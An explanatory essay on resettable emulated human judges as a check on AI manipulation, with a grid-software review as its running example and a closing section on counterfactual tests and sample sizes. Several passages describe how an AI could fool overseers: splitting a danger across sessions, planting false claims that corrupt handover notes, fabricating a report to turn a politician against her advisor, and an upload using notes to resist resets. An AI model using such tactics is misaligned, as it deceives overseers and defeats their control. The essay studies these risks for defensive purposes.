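# Resettable emulated judges as a defense against AI manipulation

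## What a resettable emulated judge is and what it is meant to prevent

A resettable emulated judge is a proposed safeguard against manipulation by an advanced AI. The judge is a human mind running as software. Its overseers save a complete copy of it before it hears anything from the AI, let it read the AI's argument and give a verdict, and then restore the saved copy so that it judges the next case with no memory of this one. The proposal is part of the study of AI oversight, or how people can check the work of a system that may know more and reason better than they do. The procedure hasn't been tried on an emulated human mind because nobody has made one.

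Suppose an AI recommends replacing the software that runs a national power grid and gives forty pages of reasons. The overseers cannot fully test the plan without carrying it out, so they give the pages to an emulation of an engineer who spent her career on grid control. The emulation reads for two hours and approves the plan.

The engineer may have approved because she recognised good reasons in the forty pages, or because the pages flattered her, hid the dangerous step in text written to tire her out, and exploited a mistake that people with her training tend to make. The overseers would see the same approval either way. Asking her which it was does not help much, since successful manipulation usually leaves its victim feeling convinced.

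### The terms

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

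The distinction matters for a judge. A model trained on the engineer's old reports might approve what she used to approve, but there is no particular reason to expect it to react as she would to a clever new argument from an AI, because her old reports do not cover that kind of input.

A saved state is a complete record of the emulation at one moment, including what the engineer knows, how tired she is, and what she was thinking about. Any number of identical copies can start from it. An exposure is one continuous run in which a copy reads or hears material from the AI. A reset ends the exposure by ending that copy and starting a new one from the saved state. Whether ending a copy is a death is a separate and serious question. The verdict is the answer the judge gives before the reset, which may be a yes or no, a score, or the name of the winner in a dispute.

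Influence is any change that the AI's material causes in the verdict, whether through good reasons or bad. Manipulation is influence that works by means other than giving the judge good reasons, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

No human emulation exists, and none is close. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the nervous system, called connectomes, only for small animals. The largest by number of neurons is the male fruit fly's, which came from a decade-long collaboration between Google and the Janelia research campus. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach".

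As of the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain tissue mapped was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than larval zebrafish neurons.

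A connectome is also a long way from a working brain. As the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" after the release of the male fly map set off a craze for videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the maker of the Beat Saber one admitted that it had overtrained on a single piece of music.

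The most ambitious of the animal efforts came a few months earlier, from the San Francisco company Eon Systems. Its virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a simplified model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, sends a handful of signals to separate controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. It describes internal state, learning, hormonal changes and the capacity of connections to change as "largely missing". These are central to an emulated judge, because the engineer has to remember page three when she reaches page forty, and a manipulator would work on her mood and tiredness.

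Two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, a preprint appeared in which a network based on a nematode worm's connectome drove a digital fly's body. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter covered the result in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can move a fly's body, lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has emulated the fly. The same caution would apply to a human emulation, where more is at stake. It might talk fluently and sound like the engineer without weighing an argument as she would.

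How much of a body an emulation needs is also an open question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A map published in *Nature* in June 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, and it is evidence against the idea that behaviour is controlled from one central place (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

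The newest project on the human brain is a Stanford team's plan to scan roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of the resulting data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the skull. Scans of blood flow cannot pick out single neurons, and a model that learns to predict them would be a simulation in the sense given above rather than an emulation, however accurate it was.

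The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades" away. That is close to the mid-century date that some experts thought feasible before 2010. Until then, any claim about how an emulated judge would behave rests on argument and on evidence from living people and language models.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of using saved states to keep a mind trustworthy goes back at least to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman was writing about economics and politics, and argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are each willing to be sacrificed for the group's aims.

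The first proposed use of saved states is to get more work done. An employer would save the emulation's state regularly and find the point at which it performed best, rested and not yet bored. For each short job, the employer would start a copy from that point and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, so an organisation could examine some of them exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software, and then trust the others. But copies change with experience, so Shulman proposed replacing each one, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy from the same state, which would prevent "ideological drift". He pictured armies, bureaucracies and police forces staffed this way, and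 saw that the arrangement could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

Shulman also proposed using the reset to enforce treaties. Suppose two states that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology, and each needs to inspect the other without giving away its own secrets. Joint monitoring teams of copies from every party would run inside a program whose code all parties can read. Any team member could raise the alarm, but only through public messages too short to hide a code. Regularly resetting the monitors to a saved state would erase whatever else they had learned, so a country could let them in without fear of leaking its secrets.

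Stuart Armstrong later proposed a toy model called "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein". The idea is to upload a scientist who is both brilliant and deeply ethical, run the upload at enormous speed, and give it the mission of making the world safe. After every hour of subjective time, the upload is reset to its original condition, keeping only a virtual book or library of notes to carry the work forward. The reset was again meant to guard against drift, since power, isolation and boredom might spoil even a very good person, and an hour leaves little time for that.

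Neither Shulman nor Armstrong was trying to detect manipulation. Shulman's workers and Armstrong's scientist are reset on a schedule, and nobody compares them with a copy that had a different experience. The treaty case seems closer to judging because the monitors report on what they see, but the reset protects the inspected country from what they remember, and their report is supposed to get out. The grid engineer's report is itself the danger, because if the AI obtained her approval by manipulation, the reset erases her memory of the forty pages but leaves the approval in place.

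In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values bring as much coordination as Shulman supposed. He also pointed to a drawback of relying on brief copies of a single mind. Copies that work at different tasks adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist would be. Hanson's objection was about innovation in an economy, but it also applies to judges. Resetting an engineer to the same morning before every case protects her from being worn down, but it also prevents her from getting better at noticing how this particular AI argues.

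### Three uses of a reset

A reset could do three jobs for the overseers of the grid plan, and they are easy to run together.

Resetting an emulated judge to a saved state can undo what the AI did to the judge. If the AI's argument left the judge with a false belief or new trust in the AI, this disappears when that copy ends. The benefit is largest over a long series of cases. An AI that talks to the same person every day for a year can study her reactions, build a relationship, and plant beliefs that it will use months later. A judge who starts each case from the same saved state carries over no such relationship or beliefs. This protection works even if the overseers never detect what the AI was attempting. However, resetting the judge does nothing about a verdict that has already gone out, and the AI may still have its own records of which approaches worked.

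Saved states also let the overseers measure how much a text influences the judge. They start two copies from the same state, give the forty pages to only one, and ask both the question about the grid. The copies were identical until then, so if the one that read the pages approves and the other refuses, either the pages or chance made the difference, and running more copies can show which. Even if the pages made the difference, that doesn't prove manipulation, because good arguments also change minds.

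The overseers can also repeat the two hours with the same pages, with the pages in another order, or with one passage cut, and the copy of the engineer in each run sees the material for the first time. Suppose the full text wins approval in nine runs out of ten, but in only two out of ten after the overseers remove a passage that contains no evidence. They would learn that approval depended heavily on that passage, something the engineer herself could not have told them.

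Shulman also imagined giving thousands or millions of copies of an emulated mind different kinds of schooling and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. This is an efficient way to find out what works on a given mind. An AI that could see the results of enough trials on one fixed judge could search the same way for the wording that the judge is least able to resist.

The overseers can do none of these things cleanly with the living engineer. She cannot forget the forty pages on request. They could bring in a new engineer for every case, which stops an AI from building on earlier conversations, but each newcomer has different knowledge and different weak points, and the supply of experts runs out. Measuring the pages' effect on her is even harder, because once she has read them, no version of her exists that spent the same two hours without them. Comparing her opinion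 with the one she held the day before is a poor substitute, because she has also had a day to think. A randomised trial on two hundred engineers would show the pages' average effect, which is useful, but not their effect on her. The overseers also cannot repeat her first reading of an argument, because the second time she knows what is coming and may be defending her earlier answer.

The emulation would give overseers powers over an experiment that no one has ever had with a human judge. Those powers may not be enough, because people would want such a judge most when the AI argues better than the judge does. An AI like that may need only one exposure to win a bad verdict, and it may win it from every copy in the same way. It is unclear which of the three uses, undoing, measuring and repeating, would still protect the overseers in that case.

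## Choosing the saved state and controlling what passes in and out

Undoing, measuring and repeating all begin from the saved state, so a flaw in it undermines all three. Suppose an AI persuaded the grid engineer last spring that a certain backup controller is reliable, and her overseers saved her state in the autumn. Every copy would start with that belief, so comparing a copy that read the AI's forty pages with one that didn't would not reveal the earlier persuasion.

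An AI could have influenced the judge without targeting her. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, mostly to ask for information or practical guidance. Even an engineer who avoids chatbots reads manuals and memos that colleagues wrote using them. An AI that worked on the emulation software might also have changed the judge without communicating with her. If human emulation is decades away, there may be no experts by then whose opinions AI has not influenced. The overseers may have to settle for one who has never dealt with the particular system she will judge.

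### Whom to save, and when

The earlier the overseers save the engineer's state, the less any AI can have manipulated her, and the less she knows. If they save it before the AI exists, that AI can't have influenced her, but she may never have seen the equipment it proposes to replace. Somebody then has to teach her, and an AI could manipulate her through the teaching material.

Shulman described a procedure that would limit the damage from slanted training material, though he meant it for ordinary work. When a job called for knowledge that an emulation lacked, the employer would let it learn, take a new snapshot, and start the short-lived copies from there. Overseers could keep every snapshot, and if they later learned that a manual was slanted, they could go back to the snapshot taken before the judge studied it and teach her from a different manual. They could also test each snapshot on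 old grid plans with known results. That would show whether she can judge plans by human engineers, which is weaker than showing that she can judge plans by an AI.

Her condition when she is saved also matters, because every copy inherits it. A 2023 blog post on a related proposal, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, uses hunger as its example. The author thinks less clearly and is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of an emulation. But the capacity to go hungry also seems to be part of what makes people care about others, so perhaps the emulation should be able to get hungry but make no decisions while it is. The author's larger complaint is that choices like whose brain to use, at what age and in what surroundings are value judgments that look like technical settings. This problem seems less serious for an engineer judging whether a grid will stay up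 than for someone judging what is good, but it doesn't go away. The engineer will weigh risk differently if the overseers save her a month after a blackout than if they save her after ten quiet years.

Shulman's employer would pick the moment of peak output, but the most productive state may not be the most sceptical one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking, resisted best. These correlations come from short conversations with living people, but they suggest choosing a judge for temperament as well as expertise.

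A single judge may also be easier to manipulate than several. If the overseers save seven different engineers, the AI has to find an argument that works on all seven, whereas running a thousand copies of one engineer doesn't add this protection. Even different engineers may share a gap in their knowledge that the AI can exploit if they all learned from the same textbook.

Finally, a saved judge's knowledge becomes outdated. An engineer saved in 2050 knows nothing about equipment installed in 2055. The quick way to update her is to start the latest saved state, brief her on what has changed, and save her again. But each update then builds on all the earlier ones, so gradual manipulation through the briefings works much as it would on a person who is never reset. The overseers could instead return to the original state every time and teach her everything that has happened since. The briefing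 gets longer each time, but she carries over no effects from earlier briefings. Neither method helps much if the AI has influenced the news used in the briefings.

### Influence that builds up

Resets work best against influence that builds up over many contacts. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, imagines such influence on a busy politician. An AI wants her to believe, falsely, that her longtime advisor is secretly undermining her. The AI has often given her good advice. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping her salvage the situation, and she learned to listen when it pushed back.

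Over the next month, she hears the claim about the advisor from several sources. Her chief of staff mentions that he has been absent a lot. A think-tank report, which the AI fabricated, shows that his foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favor, it picks the weakest there is. The post argues that she would probably not catch the lie, because it looks just like all the surprising but true things the AI has told her.

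Resetting the politician before each conversation would remove her sense of having learned a lesson and the familiarity that comes from hearing a claim repeatedly. But the think-tank report and the chief of staff's opinion would influence a new copy as before if her overseers included them in its briefing.

Evidence from living people only partly supports the idea that trust builds up. Jones and colleagues had people answer questions in science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. With feedback after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. A good record helped AI advisors more than human ones. But people generally relied heavily on the model from the start,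 and relied on it less only after finding out it was wrong.

If people start out trusting and become wary through bad experiences, then resetting the judge erases those experiences and keeps her at her most trusting. The overseers could let her find out how often the AI misleads people, using cases with known answers, and save her afterwards. But that would expose her to the AI before the save, which they were trying to avoid. Showing her recordings of other systems misleading other people might be a reasonable compromise.

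A field experiment casts more doubt on slow influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. Over the first four weeks, before any persuasion on the main topic, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. That group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the quiet arguments was growing.

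However, the quiet group had little exposure to the topic. Forty percent never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the rest had only a few. An AI that briefs an engineer every day on her own subject would have far more chances to influence her. Still, the large effect that Velez and colleagues found came from one open argument, and a reset happens too late to stop that.

### Notes from one copy to the next

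A review that takes longer than one exposure needs a way to carry work forward. In Armstrong's proposal, the scientist is reset every hour but can leave a virtual book for the next copy. One commenter pointed out that an hour tightly limits how much a copy could usefully pass on, and also worried that the scientist might use the book to pass on a plan for preventing future resets. Another argued that each copy would have to spend more of its hour absorbing what earlier copies had left, until no time remained for new work. Longer runs would fix that, but they would also give each copy more time to change, and perhaps to stop wanting to be reset.

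*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment close to this situation, with different people in place of copies. Programmers worked on mathematical coding problems for ten minutes each, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. Each problem would have taken one person working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. One participant recalled ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived through to the 41st and last person because nobody had time both to understand the program and to question it.

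Copies of one engineer would probably do better than strangers because they share her habits and abbreviations. But nobody was trying to plant the bug, whereas an AI that wrote part of the material could choose an error that busy readers tend to pass on.

Some schemes accept this risk on a large scale. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* sets out one of them, QACI, mathematically. In QACI, a simulated person can send a question, with up to a gigabyte of notes, to another simulation of the same stretch of her life, which can then do the same. The scheme's proposer admitted in discussion that strange ideas might spread through the chain, and had no answer except that it seemed unlikely.

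### A ten-session review

Suppose the AI's grid plan grows to 400 pages in ten parts. The engineer reads forty pages in a two-hour exposure, so the review takes ten copies. Part two makes the backup controller wait six seconds before it takes over from a failed main system. Part eight makes safety switches cut off a region after four seconds without a control signal. An engineer could defend either setting alone, but together they mean that any failure of the main system blacks out a region before the backup starts.

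Without notes, the second copy approves part two and the eighth approves part eight, but nobody sees both numbers. The AI can get both parts approved without deceiving anyone, by spreading the danger over two sessions.

With free notes, the eighth copy may catch the conflict, because the second wrote down "backup waits six seconds". But an AI that expects the notes can write text meant to influence them. It adds a paragraph to part two falsely claiming that the safety switches always take at least ten seconds to act. The second copy believes it and writes "switch timing fine, no need to recheck". The eighth copy would have checked that claim if it had come from the AI, but she skips the check because the note comes from another copy of herself and is in her own shorthand.

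The chance that the notes contain a false claim rises with every session, whatever the rate per session. To take an invented figure, if each session has an independent 5% chance of adding a false claim, the tenth copy starts with at least one in 37% of reviews, since 1 − 0.95⁹ is about 0.37. Without notes, the tenth copy inherits no false claims. Notes also take time to read: if every copy leaves five pages, the tenth has 45 pages to read, which takes two and a quarter hours, longer than her whole exposure.

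A fixed form works better in this example. Before hearing anything from the AI, the engineer writes a form that asks for every time limit in a part of the plan, in seconds, with a page number. The second copy enters six and the eighth enters four, and a clerk can check both entries against the plan. The form has no space for comments, so neither copy can use it to pass on the false reassurance. But the form works only because the engineer thought to ask about timing. An AI that knows what is on the form can put the danger in something it doesn't ask about.

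Software teams already rely on handovers like this, because a language-model agent starts each session with no memory of the last one. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison with engineers who work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) credits progress on long jobs to structured feature lists, compulsory tests, and a record of each change. This is good evidence that agents without memory can finish long tasks if the handover has a strict format. It does not show whether such a handover is secure, because the format was meant to prevent confusion and no one was trying to smuggle anything through it.

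Shulman's short public messages are stricter still. His monitors could raise an alarm and say little else, which made sense because he feared a monitor might deliberately smuggle out secrets. The engineer is honest but may have been fooled. Limiting her to a short message keeps the AI from sending a long, tailored argument through her to the next copy, but a short message such as "part two is safe" can still be false.

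### Verdicts that change the world

Even if the copies pass no notes, each verdict has consequences that later copies will hear about. Suppose the first copy approves a trial of the new software in one region. A year later the overseers ask a fresh copy whether to extend it. They tell her, truthfully, that the trial has run without a fault, that 300 operators have retrained on the new system, and that going back would be expensive. She doesn't remember the first decision, but its effects have changed the question she has to answer. If the AI won the first approval by manipulation, that manipulation also strengthened the case for the second.

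One of Armstrong's commenters made the general point that a reset returns the upload to its starting state but leaves the world changed, and the world can store information just as memory can. Even if the upload was willing to accept resets at first, nobody can guarantee that a copy waking up in a changed world will be equally willing, or that it will reach the same verdict about a grid.

The overseers could collect all the verdicts before acting on any, which is practical for ten sessions over a week but not for decisions spread over ten years. They could leave the trial out of the briefing, but then the judge would be deciding about a grid that no longer exists. They could have people write the briefing without the AI's help, but the politician's case shows how hard that might be, because the sources that seemed to support the AI's claim all led back to the AI. The AI may also carry something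 across the resets if it learns from how earlier copies of the judge reacted.

### A judge who never hears the AI

The most drastic remedy is to let nothing in. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, worked out a version of this for a different purpose, giving an AI a goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find the right one. Christiano's process begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places that person in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer and as much time as she wants. She can make copies of herself for company, run simulations, and think. Whatever values she settles on become the AI's goal. Nobody has to run any of this, because the AI only has to reason about what she would conclude. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem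 of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

The definition has no place for input from the AI, but a reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary for LessWrong, doubted that this was enough, because the person could work out how the AI would respond to each answer she might give. Its likely behaviour could then sway her even if it sent her no message. Another commenter called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", since the imaginary environment has to keep an AI out instead of confining one. The commenter concluded that the process should take no input and give its result blind, and that the person should avoid running the AI inside her own simulations.

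That last condition depends on her, and Christiano expected that she might well simulate the AI to steer it in detail. Isolation also doesn't prevent changes that come from within. One commenter thought that a person shut away to answer a moral question might become mentally ill after ten years, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she could make herself a pleasant environment with plenty of company, but he agreed that her values might change in other ways, for example when she realised that her situation was hypothetical. Resets could limit such drift, but she would then need notes to carry years of thinking from one reset to the next. Christiano later came to prefer deliberation by real people in the real world, where the AI is no longer isolated from them and they have to be able to detect tampering.

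Complete isolation doesn't work for the power grid review, because a judge who never reads the AI's forty pages cannot say whether they are right. Before the review starts, an isolated judge can still write the form and state what evidence would change her mind. She can also give her own opinion on replacing the software, which the overseers can compare with the opinion of a copy who has read the AI's case.

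## Comparing copies that heard the AI with copies that did not

A counterfactual test measures how the AI's material changed the verdicts by comparing those of exposed copies, which received the material, with those of unexposed copies. The simplest test needs only two copies of the grid engineer, one that has read the AI's forty pages and one that hasn't.

### The effect on one judge

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Let Y₁ be the engineer's verdict after reading the pages, and Y₀ the verdict she would give at the same moment if she had not read them. The effect of the pages on her verdict is Y₁ − Y₀. It is 1 if the pages turned a refusal into an approval, −1 if they turned an approval into a refusal, and 0 if her verdict would have been the same either way.

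This way of defining an effect is standard in statistics. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives a well-known account of it, building on work by Donald Rubin. Nobody can observe both values on the same subject, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. Likewise, once the living engineer reads the pages, nobody can observe Y₀.

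Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume either that two subjects respond identically or that one subject returns to its earlier condition between trials. This works for a lamp, which anyone can switch on and off to see what the switch does, but not for engineers, who differ from each other and cannot forget the forty pages they have read. The second is to estimate the average effect over many people rather than the effect on each person.

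With an emulation, the overseers can treat the engineer more like the lamp. They can verify that two copies start out identical, bit for bit, whereas Holland's laboratory scientist could only prepare samples carefully until they looked the same. The overseers must still assume that only the pages differ between the two runs, so they keep the simulated room, the clock and the wording of the question the same.

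### What experiments on people can measure

Studies of persuasion in living people can estimate only average effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to talk with a human or AI persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their final ratings estimates the average effect of the persuasion.

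The researchers could also look at narrower groups. The AI's lead over human persuaders was about 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement. These are still averages. They know how a participant rated a policy before and after an AI argued for it, but not how she would have rated it after the neutral chat instead.

Holland warned that when effects vary a lot between people, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest. The tiny average shift that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of quiet persuasion could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that a few people moved a lot. An election official may need only the average, but the overseers of the grid need to know the effect on one engineer's approval.

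Asking the same person before and after an argument may not accurately measure the argument's effect on that person. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rate the claim again. As a check, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely moved. But the paper notes that people may be reluctant to move far from their first answer, and that some may report a change because they think the researchers want one.

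Asking judges for their opinion before they hear the AI may also change that opinion. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that people who state an attitude repeatedly come to hold it more strongly. With an emulation, the overseers don't need to question the exposed copy beforehand, because they can ask the unexposed copy instead.

Holden Karnofsky suggested a similar test in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Copies of one digital person would hear the same arguments from speakers who appeared to differ in race or gender, and compare their conclusions. He presented this as a way for people to find their own biases, and expected such experiments to be much cheaper and more conclusive than today's randomised trials. He didn't discuss an AI trying to persuade the copies.

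### Running the test

For the grid plan, the procedure might go as follows.

1. The AI hands over its final forty pages before the test begins, and every exposed copy gets exactly that text. If the AI talked with each copy instead, it would say something different each time, and it might behave better whenever it suspected a test.
2. People write the question and a half-page description of the plan. Every copy gets both, since an engineer who has never heard of the plan has nothing to judge.
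3. The overseers decide how many copies to run, what the unexposed copies will do with their time, and how small a difference would still worry them. They write this down before they see any verdicts.
4. They start the copies from one saved state and assign them to groups at random, so that a quirk of one computer doesn't affect only the exposed copies.
5. Each copy answers once, and the overseers record the verdict and end the copy.
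6. They subtract the approval rate of the unexposed copies from that of the exposed ones.

A live conversation is harder to test than a fixed text. The overseers could let the AI talk with each exposed copy separately, but they would then measure the average effect of whatever the AI said. They could replay one recorded conversation to many copies, but a copy would soon notice that the AI was answering questions she hadn't asked.

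### One pair of runs or many

Software is deterministic if the same starting point and the same input always produce the same output. With a deterministic emulation, one pair of runs is enough to show whether the pages changed the verdict under those exact conditions, because repeating the pair would produce the same two verdicts. If the exposed copy approves and the unexposed copy refuses, the pages caused the difference.

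The exact conditions matter a great deal, though, because an engineer who is close to undecided might change her verdict if the simulated room is one degree warmer or a page break falls in a different place. Real neurons are also noisy. An emulation would probably imitate the noise with random numbers, and a deterministic run replays one particular sequence of them. The overseers presumably want to know whether the pages work more generally, so they would run many copies with different sequences anyway.

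Holland made the same point with his light switch example. If the light has been flickering for no apparent reason, flicking the switch once doesn't show what the switch does.

Suppose the engineer approves 30% of the time without the pages and 45% of the time with them. (These figures, like her other approval rates below, are invented.) In a single pair of runs, with independent noise in each, the exposed copy approves while the unexposed copy refuses 31.5% of the time, since 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315. The opposite happens 16.5% of the time, which would wrongly suggest that the pages make her less likely to approve. The two copies agree in the remaining 52%, which would suggest that the pages have no effect. If the pages did nothing and both rates were 30%, the two copies would still disagree 42% of the time.

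With many copies in each group, the overseers can compare approval rates instead of two single verdicts. The difference, here 15 percentage points, is how much the pages changed the engineer's likelihood of approving. The overseers cannot tell from it which of the approving copies would have refused without the pages.

### How many copies it takes

The number of copies depends on two risks that the overseers choose in advance. They might accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none, which statisticians call testing at the 5% level. They might also want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called 80% power. If p₀ is the approval rate without the pages and p₁ the rate with them, the number needed in each group is approximately

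n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. The first corresponds to the 5% level, allowing for effects in either direction, and the second to 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no verdicts vary by chance. For a rise from 30% to 45%, it is 0.21 + 0.2475 = 0.4575. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 20.33, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 160 copies per group.

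Detecting smaller effects takes far more copies, because the difference is squared in the denominator. The last column assumes that every copy in both groups runs for two hours.

| Approval without the pages | Approval with them | Copies per group | Simulated hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 40 | 160 |
| 30% | 45% | 160 | 640 |
| 30% | 40% | 354 | about 1,400 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,374 | about 5,500 |
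| 30% | 31% | about 33,300 | about 133,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of copies needed. Detecting a change of one percentage point, as in the last row, takes a total of about fifteen years of uninterrupted experience for the engineer.

A test that finds no difference can also be misleading. If 160 copies in each group approve at the same 30% rate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about ten percentage points on either side of zero. The overseers could rule out a large effect, but they could not rule out that the pages raised her approval rate by eight points.

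How much a small effect matters depends on how the overseers turn verdicts into a decision. If they run many copies of an engineer and follow the majority, they will usually reject the plan when each copy has a 48% chance of approving it and accept it when that chance is 52%. A four-point increase could therefore reverse the decision, and detecting it would take about 2,450 copies per group. If the overseers require 90% approval instead, a small increase from 48% would not help the AI, but one from 88% could.

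### What to compare the pages with

An effect is always relative to some alternative, as Holland stressed. The effect of the forty pages has no definite size until the overseers specify what the unexposed copies did instead. The table below gives five options with invented approval rates. Copies that read the AI's pages approve 45% of the time.

| What the unexposed copies do | Approval | What the comparison isolates |
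|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, with no material | 30% | Everything about the two hours with the AI's pages, including tiredness |
| Read neutral material of equal length | 32% | What the pages contain, apart from the effort of reading |
| Think about the plan alone for two hours | 36% | What the pages add to her own thinking |
| Read the same facts, restated plainly by another source | 38% | Wording, order, emphasis and trust in the source |
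| Read the opposite case, argued equally hard | 20% | How far one-sided argument moves her in either direction |

Unexposed copies that answer immediately take the least compute to run, but they are fresh, while the exposed copies have been reading for two hours. A tired engineer might approve a plan just to be finished. Giving the unexposed copies neutral material to read makes both groups equally tired. Experiments on people also use neutral material. Velez and colleagues had their control group chat about autumn, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used travel. Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* concerned AI chatbots, so merely talking to one might have changed people's views on those topics.

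No text is neutral in every way. Forty pages about medieval cheese might bore the engineer and make her careless, and forty about another grid might remind her of a blackout. Porter and Velez reviewed how researchers choose neutral texts in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (2021) and found the practice inconsistent. They recommended averaging over many neutral texts when nobody knows which side effects matter, and they generated 5,000 such texts with an early language model. The overseers could follow this advice by giving each unexposed copy a different text.

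A separate group of copies should think about the issue without hearing the AI, because thinking about an issue can also change opinions. Downing and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Abraham Tesser showing that people's attitudes to something become more extreme when they think about it for longer. Hewitt and colleagues believed their travel chat ruled out the effect of thinking about the issue independently, but people planning a holiday with a chatbot have little chance to think about tax reform.

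A plain restatement of the facts comes closest to separating the effect of what the AI said from the effect of how it said it. In the table, the restatement accounts for 8 of the 15 points, and wording, emphasis and trust in the source account for the other 7. But reliably detecting that 7-point difference, between 38% and 45%, takes about 770 copies per group, nearly five times as many as the original comparison. With 160 copies per group, the overseers would have about a one in four chance of detecting it.

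They would also have to decide what counts as a fact. If the AI falsely writes that the safety switches take at least ten seconds to act, a faithful restatement repeats the error, and the lie seems to have had no effect because both groups believed it. The comparison could miss a large effect this way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. So somebody has to check the claims before restating them and add any important facts the AI left out. The comparison then measures the effect of the AI's errors and omissions as well as its style.

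If the engineer's approval rate differs widely between the two texts, the overseers learn more about her than about the texts. If she approves 45% of the time after one and 20% after the other, whoever chooses her reading can move her approval rate by 25 points. This holds only if the two texts are equally well argued, which is hard to arrange when the AI argues better than any person available to answer it. The overseers could ask the AI to write both, but it might put less effort into the side it doesn't favour.

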